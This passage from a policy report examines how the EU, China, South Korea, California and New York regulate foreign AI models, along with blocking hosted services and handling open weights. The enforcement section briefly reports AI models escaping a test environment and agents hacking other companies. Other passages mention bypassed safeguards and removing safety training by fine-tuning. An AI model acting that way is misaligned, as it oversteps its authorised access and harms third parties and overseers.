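| Commission's power to fine providers of those models; duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot; machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marks for systems released earlier; bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
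| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

If Northlight sells its chatbot to the bank today, it must therefore meet the model duties and the transparency rules, but not the high-risk rules. The new bans on sexual images are narrower than the table shows. They cover systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. The developer of an ordinary image generator therefore has to build in protections.

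The delay gives developers an incentive to sell early. A high-risk system already on the EU market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The European Union amendments clarify that a developer who lawfully sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A foreign company with a finished hiring product therefore has good reason to find one European customer before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption is less useful to developers who redesign their products every few months, as many do.

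### Who checks, and what they can do

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since July it has also supervised most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as Northlight's chatbot, with exceptions for critical infrastructure, the courts and a few other areas. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including the bank. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

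The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model. For the systems it supervises, it can also order a company to explain how a system works, preserve its records and admit inspectors. But the inspectors may enter only business premises "located in the Union", and Northlight has none. They can inspect remotely, but they see only what the company connects them to. To check in person whether the weights in Toronto are secure, officials would need Canada's help.

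The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for intentional or negligent breaches of the model rules at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Northlight's maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €9 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face €300 million. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines under the system rules: €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. To make a company cooperate over a system, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which for Northlight would be about €41,000 a day.

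Because the maximum fines depend on worldwide turnover, they are severe for a developer that sells little in Europe. Northlight's maximum fine under the model rules equals two and a half years of its European sales. This gives it a strong reason to comply if it stays, but also a reason to leave. For a developer with a large European business, the value of that business would outweigh the reason to leave. A government that raises fines to deter violations may therefore cause the companies with the least at stake in its market to withdraw.

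The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict its model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. If the terms mean what they do in the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall takes the model back from customers or disables it. For a hosted model, either would mean switching off European access.

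Short of withdrawal or recall, the Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with the basic model duties or to reduce a risk. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, a test that the clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

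A "request" under Article 93 is in practice an order for any company that can be made to pay a fine, because a provider that refuses can be fined under Article 101. If a provider can't be made to pay, Article 93 contains no way to remove the model without its help. The AI Office has a stronger tool against AI systems, because its general powers as a market authority let it have access to a website restricted as a last resort.

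### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published the next day. A week earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The amending law requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure.

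The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggests.

In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Brussels had not previously publicly raised a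 recall over specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the affair as the first test of enforcement. The AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, but lawyers disputed whether the Act reached that far, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The case could depend on whether the model was already on the market. If it was not when it misbehaved in a test, the Act's exemption for testing before release may cover it. The Commission would have a better case if the same model was already on sale in Europe.

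The incident also shows that a model can do damage in Europe before its developer has offered it to anyone there, which is a limit of using sale as the trigger.

### China checks before launch

China's trigger is narrower than the EU's, but its officials intervene earlier. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images or other content. The Measures do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. If the Frankfurt bank were in Shanghai, Northlight's deal with it would fall outside the Measures as long as only employees used the chatbot.

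If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, the provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Technical requirements issued in February 2024 specify much of what the authorities check. The provider has to inspect at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand, and at least 96% must be free of prohibited content. It must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. Separate tests check that the model refuses nearly all the questions it should refuse and that it doesn't refuse harmless ones. Many of the prohibited categories are political, so passing the assessment is only weak evidence of safety in the sense that concerns the EU's AI Office.

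Under the Measures, sanctions for domestic companies include warnings and orders to suspend the service. For a foreign service that breaks the rules, Article 20 instead directs the national internet regulator to notify the relevant bodies so that they can take "technical measures" against it. China can therefore act even if the provider refuses to pay a fine or answer a letter.

Checking before launch also avoids the EU's problem of discovering faults after customers already depend on a product. But it delays developers, as it did Baidu with ERNIE, and gives officials wide discretion. A foreign company may struggle to get through the process without a Chinese partner. Apple, for example, turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China.

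### South Korea asks for a local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and has the broadest trigger of these laws. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, whether or not the company sells anything there.

The duty to appoint a representative applies only to AI companies that have no address or place of business in Korea and pass one of the size thresholds in the implementing decree: 1 trillion won in yearly revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. Small foreign firms therefore avoid the cost of a local representative. The EU's rule for general-purpose models has no size threshold, so a startup with no European office needs a representative even if it has only one European customer.

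A foreign developer's Korean representative submits the results of the developer's safety measures for the most computationally demanding models and handles requests to the science ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", Korea's rough equivalent of high-risk. If the representative breaks the law in carrying out these tasks, the law treats the foreign company as having broken it. The ministry can also investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them.

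The penalty for failing to appoint a representative, or for disobeying such an order, is at most 30 million won (about €21,000), and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A representative may cost more than that to employ, so a developer that cares only about the fine could find it cheaper to ignore the duty. Large companies will probably appoint one anyway because they want good relations with the Korean government.

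### California and New York regulate by size

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whether or not they sell it. Its main duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which excludes Northlight. The definitions do not require a developer to have any connection with California, but a court would look for one because the US Constitution limits a state's power over companies that do no business there.

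California's law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office summaries of its assessments of risks from models it uses internally. The EU exempts much pre-release activity, so California's law reaches further on this point, at least for companies under the state's jurisdiction.

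The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Officials do not test models before release, and the law does not let them stop a release. Anthropic's October proposal for court orders against dangerous models would therefore have been a real change.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The bill that lawmakers originally passed barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

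| Law | Trigger | What officials check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Supplying a model or system in the EU, or use of a system's output there | Documents, risk management and, if needed, the model | For model providers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| China | Offering a generative service to the public in mainland China | Training data and answers, before launch | Suspension; technical measures against foreign services |
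| South Korea | An effect on the Korean market or users | Safety reports and suspected violations | Corrective orders; up to 30 million won |
| California | Training a frontier model, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Published framework, model reports and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model partly in the state | Much the same as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

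California and New York impose access conditions only in a loose sense. A foreign developer that wants to do business there has to publish its safety practices, but if it doesn't, it faces a fine and can keep selling. The two states' laws work mainly because many of the world's leading developers have their offices, staff and money in the United States. Neither state has much power over a Chinese developer whose model Californians use, as OpenAI complained to the White House.

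### When the developer has nothing in the country

Any of these governments can impose duties on a foreign company, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no staff, assets or customers in the country, because courts generally do not enforce another country's regulatory penalties. The Dutch data protection authority faced this problem in September 2024, when it fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet, replied that it had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and called the decision unenforceable.

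A representative only partly fills the gap. It gives the regulator an address and a copy of the documents, but the fines in Article 101 apply to the model's provider, not to the representative. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign, and the regulator loses its local contact when it has the most questions. The resignation matters chiefly because a foreign provider needs a representative to put its next model on the market, so the sanction behind the duty is again the loss of market access.

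Regulators can often put more pressure on a foreign developer through its customers than through its representative. The bank in Frankfurt is a deployer inside the EU, with its own duties and a licence to protect. If supervisors told it that Northlight's chatbot was unlawful, it would very likely cancel the contract, and Northlight would lose the income without a Canadian court being involved. But the Act places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and officials could hardly pursue millions of them. Threats to deny access should therefore work best on developers who sell to businesses, and less well on free services with a foreign provider and no European advertisers.

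Even Northlight would lose no more than €6 million in European sales if it were shut out of the EU market, and its lost profit would be smaller. If guarding its weights to the EU's standard costs €8 million a year, it will leave that market, and its weights in Toronto will be no safer than before.

Governments also have to know which models to keep out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most did relatively well on laws and institutions but worse on technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI, or for reporting incidents. A country with these gaps could quickly copy the EU's definitions of supply and output, but it would need far longer to train people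 to examine foreign models and to find a way to cut off those that fail.

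## Shutting out a hosted model

A government has its best chance of keeping a model out when the model is hosted, because the provider handles every request. When someone in Milan types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI can refuse to answer, and it usually knows something about the sender, such as an account, a rough location and, for paying customers, a card number.

If the provider ignores an order to stop, the government can turn to the businesses that connect it with its customers.

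| Who receives the order | What the order can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Service to everyone it can identify as local | Users who hide their location, or anyone at all if the provider refuses |
| Banks and card companies | Paid subscriptions and most API use | Free use, and payment through a foreign affiliate |
| App stores | New downloads of the app | The website, and apps already on people's phones |
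| Cloud platforms that resell the model | Business use through those platforms | Accounts held directly with the developer |
| Internet providers | Ordinary visits to the website or app | Connections routed through another country, and other companies' products that use the model |
| Business customers | Use by firms with licences or assets to protect | Private individuals, and staff who use their own accounts |

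China blocks foreign services through its internet providers, so it doesn't need the developer's help. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) examined interference with the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. China blocked ChatGPT and Poe, a site that lets people try many companies' models. Leaving such sites open would have made the ban on ChatGPT easier to avoid. But the study found that China blocked some tools while leaving close substitutes open.

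### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked users there and told the authority it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so Italy did not need to block ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported.

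The authority set its terms for ChatGPT's return in a notice of 12 April (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain how it handled personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users in Italy to declare that they were adults. It also had to change the legal ground it cited for training on users' data. It had until September to introduce a system for verifying ages.

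ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it had become unavailable there (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the authority's statement that OpenAI had given additional information to Europeans and, in some cases, to people outside Europe. Italy's order had therefore slightly changed the service in other countries.

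OpenAI returned so quickly partly because the demands were modest. It had to write notices and build forms, but not train a new model. A government that demanded months of safety tests would have to expect a longer or permanent absence.

The suspension still achieved more than the fine that followed. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the alleged breaches, which include failing to report a data leak and failing to identify a legal basis before training its models. The Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). By then, nearly three years had passed since OpenAI made changes to regain access.

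Some Italians probably got round the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user seem to be in another country. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, found that Italian searches for "VPN" rose significantly during the ban and fell back afterwards. Even so, Italian developers' output fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban began, which suggests that many of them lost access.

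Evidence from countries where OpenAI itself does not offer ChatGPT, including China and Russia, is more discouraging. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and ran it on scientific preprints. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of them, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere. Use was still higher in restricted countries when the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, so a greater need for help with English does not seem to explain all of the difference. The result may not hold for the general public, because scientists are more resourceful than most users and polishing an abstract takes only one session.

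How much these gaps matter depends on the purpose of the block. A government that wants to deny a developer revenue can tolerate some scientists getting around it. But if the aim is to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon, even a few evasions are a serious problem, because the people who take the trouble to evade the block may include someone seeking such a weapon.

### DeepSeek left the app stores but kept its website

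DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a popular free chatbot, had less to lose in Italy than OpenAI. When the Garante asked it for information in January 2025, its two operating companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. They also claimed that EU privacy law did not apply to them and said they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

The Garante disagreed, because people in Italy were using the service. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It found, among other breaches, that they stored the data in China and had not appointed a representative in the EU. On the day of the order, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. The Garante addressed the order only to the two companies,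 not to Italy's internet providers.

The service seems to have remained available in Italy. In June 2025 the country's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that it could produce false information. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported in January that the AGCM had closed the case in exchange for binding commitments. By April, according to AGCM (2026), permanent warnings in Italian had appeared below the chat window. Another Italian authority had ordered the service to stop handling Italians' data 15 months earlier, but the warnings would serve little purpose if nobody in Italy could use the chatbot.

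DeepSeek's cooperation with the AGCM suggests that it had some regard for Italian law. Adding a warning is easy, but the Garante objected to where the company kept its data, which is much harder to change.

Other governments chose narrower measures. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the advice of the country's privacy regulator, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The app returned to Korean stores in April, after the company revised its privacy policy. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025, which left the two American companies to decide whether to remove it. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices. Such a ban is easy to enforce because the government owns the devices, but it doesn't restrict private use.

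Both OpenAI and DeepSeek could have blocked Italian users with similar ease. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and changed its service to do so, while DeepSeek denied that it was in the market at all. Such an order has little force when the provider has little profit at stake, as DeepSeek probably had in Italy. To keep such a service out against its will, a government would have to use its own internet providers, as China does. (Even that would not affect downloaded copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models.)

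### An order that Anthropic could not apply to some users only

In June 2026 the United States restricted two hosted models by limiting whom an American developer could serve. The order was an export restriction, not a market-access condition, but it tested whether a provider can tell which users it may serve.

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for selected partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to access either model, even inside the United States. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

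Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all its customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship. Business users are harder to identify, because the provider may know only the company that holds the account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a foreign employee may reach a restricted model through a coding tool, a sales platform or an automated agent. Some of these tools switch to the newest model automatically, so the customer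 may not realise that its staff are using it.

The first partial solution was to approve organisations instead of individuals. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so Anthropic no longer had to check each employee's passport. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said it would restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible, so an order that covered only a developer's own website would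 have missed these channels.

Market-access conditions usually depend on where people are, which makes them easier to apply than the American order. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy without withdrawing it elsewhere. But a government might want a narrower condition, such as allowing only licensed laboratories to use a model's most advanced biology functions. Unless the provider already checks its customers' identities, it may have to withdraw those functions from everyone, as Anthropic did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's difficulty as blocking only foreigners at short notice. Regulators would therefore cause less disruption if they gave providers a few months to build identity checks.

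The suspension also changed the product. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic offered this version worldwide, so the American order affected programmers in many other countries.

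### Models inside other products

A foreign model can also enter a country inside another company's product. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that when Italy suspended ChatGPT, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot stayed available even though it ran on OpenAI's technology. The Garante was concerned about how ChatGPT handled personal data, so leaving Copilot available made sense. If it had been concerned about the underlying models, the suspension would have left one of their main commercial uses untouched.

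The seller of such a product is often a local firm with assets and a reputation to protect. A regulator can order it to disclose which models it uses and to replace any that fail the standard. The order will work only if the firm knows which models it uses, and Greenberg Traurig's account of automatic upgrades makes that doubtful. Regulators may need to require firms to keep an inventory of the models they use, including those inside software they buy.

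Regulators find it harder to act when the product comes from abroad. A software company in Vietnam, for example, could use an uncertified model to write programs for European clients. The model would never serve anyone in Europe, and an inspector examining the finished program could not tell which model wrote it. The same is true of an engineering drawing, a translated manual or a machine part that an AI system helped design.

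If officials worry that an imported product may be faulty, they can test it. A brake has to stop a car whichever AI model helped design it. But if they worry that thieves could steal the model's weights, or that the model could help someone make a weapon, they can't assess those risks by testing the brake. All they can do at the border is stop European customers from indirectly paying the developer.

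Banning imports of software that relies on a hosted model would be an expensive way to put pressure on the model's developer. If a Vietnamese company sells €10 million of such software to Europe and spends 3% of that revenue on the model, the developer receives €300,000. A ban would disrupt €10 million of trade to withhold that sum, and the company could keep using the model for customers elsewhere. It would make more sense to ask exporters in a few sensitive sectors to declare which models they use, though officials would have trouble checking the declarations.

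### Why binding only the local seller can backfire

A government that accepts that it cannot regulate a foreign developer might regulate only the local firm that builds on the developer's model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show how this could make the final product less safe than no rule at all in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

Their model is a game between a developer, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use and sells the result. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The developer then chooses how much to invest in performance and safety, and the specialist can add more of each. Customers pay more for a better and safer product, and the two players share the revenue. If either would lose money, it can refuse to take part, and both get nothing.

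In the paper's basic example, each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, which the players split equally. Each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Performance works the same way and does not affect the cost of safety, so the two can be treated separately.

Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, beyond which more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason, bringing the product's safety to 0.5.

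Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule makes it less safe. The developer now knows that if it invests nothing, the specialist will have to supply the full 0.4. The developer would then earn half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost. If it continued to invest 0.25, it would earn half of 0.5 and pay 0.0625, leaving 0.1875. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the specialist does only what the law requires.

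The table works through this example with four sets of rules. The profits are those from safety alone.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
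| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

In the last row, the product's safety doubles and both companies are better off than without regulation. They could not have achieved this with a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would save money by adding less safety than it promised. The developer would expect this and invest less itself. A rule that binds both companies assures each that the other will do its part.

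A strict rule for the specialist alone does not backfire in this sense. With a minimum of 0.7, the product's safety is 0.7, which is better than 0.5. But the developer still contributes nothing, which matters if it sells the same model in other countries.

Extending the example to two equal countries shows why. With no rules, the developer earns revenue in both countries from one investment, so it raises the model's safety to 0.5 and the product in each country reaches 0.75. If one country requires its sellers to reach 0.8, the developer cuts the model's safety to 0.25. The product in the regulated country reaches 0.8, but the product in the other country falls to 0.5. This leakage occurs without any company relocating or losing a customer. The effect would be smaller if the regulated country were a small part of the developer's market, because the developer would lose more elsewhere by neglecting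 safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever costs take this quadratic form and both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. That covers many cases, but real companies may not fit the game's assumptions. The game treats safety as a single number that either company can raise and the specialist can never lower. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, a specialist that adapts a model can weaken its safeguards. The game also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it, which is plausible for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes but less so for protection against the theft of weights.

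Some safety work can be done only by the developer. The Frankfurt bank could add filters to Northlight's chatbot and have staff check its answers, but it could not secure Northlight's computers in Toronto. A rule that binds only the bank, however strict, therefore cannot protect against risks like theft.

The European Commission's guidelines come close to such a rule when a developer excludes the EU by contract, because the duties for the model then pass to the firm that builds on it. A government could avoid this transfer of duties by forbidding local firms to build on a model unless its developer has met the standard. It would need no power over the developer, because it could enforce the ban against firms in its own territory. The developer would have to comply or lose its direct sales and every local company that builds on its model.

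## Open-weight models, which need no seller

A ban on building with an unapproved model threatens its developer with the loss of paying customers, but a developer that gives its weights away may not have any.

In the earlier arithmetic, the developer's profit in the regulated market (R) is then close to zero, so almost any compliance cost would make it leave. Leaving takes little effort, as Meta showed when it excluded Europeans from some Llama models with a clause in the licence. But people who ignore the clause can still download the model. The regulator therefore loses a company it could have negotiated with, while residents keep access to a product that failed to meet the standard. If the model were hosted, the developer's withdrawal would at least end that access.

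Publication is also irreversible. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for every user, but if the weights had been public, anyone who preferred the old version could have kept it. People with a copy can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further on examples of it answering questions it used to refuse, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

### What a government can still reach

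*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Market-access conditions need chokepoints too, and open-weight models still have several. The largest models are too big for a laptop, so many businesses rent servers to run them or pay a hosting company to do it. Regulators can reach these suppliers because they have offices, staff and bank accounts.

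| Target | What a government can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Order them to remove the files | Copies on foreign sites, or passed from person to person |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Forbid them to run a model that failed its tests | Foreign hosts, and people with their own servers |
| Businesses that use the model | Make them declare it and replace it | Staff who run a smaller version privately |
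| Public bodies | Stop buying the model and products built on it | The rest of the economy |
| The developer's paid services | Admit them only if the developer meets the standard | The free weights |
| The developer's next model | Withhold chips and other supplies | Models it has already published |

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends acting through the companies that provide access to models, since they are often in the best position to deal with misuse. The paper makes this point in defence of open models, but the approach also suits a regulator. A hosting company sees its customers' requests, can add filters and can switch a model off, so for those customers an open-weight model works like any other hosted model.

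The developer may also have revenue to lose, even though the download is free. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes open weights as the free part of a business that makes its money elsewhere. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud platform. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer its Kimi K3 model. Its revenue from paid API access has reportedly tripled since it released K3.

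A government could bar Moonshot from selling its paid API in the country unless Moonshot also tested its open models before publishing them. Moonshot's incentive to comply would be proportional to its paid sales there, but a university or state-funded laboratory would have almost no incentive to test its own models.

Future releases also give regulators some influence. Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models depend less on the weights they have than on the next, better version. This dependence could help a regulator, because a business that wants support and regular updates has reason to choose a model its government accepts. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can keep using an old copy for as long as it is good enough.

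### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU relaxes its rules for some open models. If a developer publishes a general-purpose model's weights, with information on its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence, it does not have to write the technical documentation or give information to companies that build on the model. A foreign developer also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU. Developers using the exemption must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, so it does not excuse the Chinese developers whose summaries the AI Accountability Lab could not find.

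The Act does not cover open-source systems, as distinct from models, unless they are high-risk, are banned or need a transparency notice.

The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires users above a certain size to obtain a separate licence. Kimi K3 might not qualify because its licence has a clause for large hosting businesses. Sharma notes that Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause.

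None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, so its developer must meet the full set of duties even if it gives the model away. But some of these duties work poorly for open weights. Guarding the weights against theft is pointless after publication, and a developer can hardly report incidents involving copies it cannot see. Testing before release matters most because the developer can still decide not to publish.

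The computing threshold for systemic risk may also miss capable models. A developer can train a model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation, to make it more capable with less computing power. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would have to notice the model first, and it might notice an open release only after thousands of people have a copy.

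### Why developers give models away

Whether the exemption encourages more open releases depends on why developers make them. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the AI race as a contest in which each developer cares about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. A developer that opens its model progresses faster because it gains outside contributors and a better reputation among recruits, but its rivals also progress faster because they can study and build on what it published. Opening is worthwhile if the developer gains at least as much as its best rival does.

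Suppose the leader has reached 100 on some scale of progress and a follower has reached 80. If the follower opens its model, it gains 5 and the leader, which has little to learn from it, gains 2, so the gap falls from 20 to 17. If the leader opened its model, it would also gain 5, but the follower might gain 8, and the gap would again fall to 17. The follower therefore opens its model, while the leader keeps its model closed.

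This fits the current pattern, in which American companies keep their best models closed and Chinese companies publish models that are somewhat behind. It is a problem for a regulator, because the follower's reasons for opening its models do not depend on sales in any particular country. But the game leaves out money, and the paid services of Alibaba and Moonshot suggest that revenue matters as well.

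### When an exemption changes the decision

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does include revenue. Its game has the same two players as the earlier one on weak safety rules, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model. Here the regulator rewards openness instead of safety, and it sets two parameters. The threshold θ is how open a model must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, to count as open source. The penalty p is the regulatory cost the developer bears if its model falls below θ.

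After the regulator announces both, the companies bargain over how to share revenue. The developer chooses an openness level ω, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. More openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist, but the developer gives up licence and subscription income in exchange for a smaller gain in reputation. The developer's profit is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

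The last term applies only if ω is below θ. The model's performance is α₀ at the start and α₁ after the specialist's work. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its reputational gain from an open one is ε, and the cost of running the model is c.

As an example, take a strong model with α₀ = 1, and let δ be 0.5, ε be 0.15 and c be 0.01. Without regulation, the developer keeps the model almost entirely closed and earns 0.49. The table shows its choice under four policies. (The figures keep δ fixed, whereas in the full game it changes with the bargaining.)

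| Threshold (θ) | Penalty (p) | Profit if closed | Profit if it meets the threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.39** | 0.25 | Stay closed and pay |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.19 | **0.25** | Open |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.19** | 0.13 | Stay closed and pay |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.12 | Withdraw |

Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 leads the developer to open its model. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 then reverses this, because meeting the stricter definition of open source costs the developer more than paying the penalty. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer releases nothing. When the developer pays the penalty and keeps its model closed, both companies are worse off and the model is no more open, which Qiu and colleagues call a deadweight loss.

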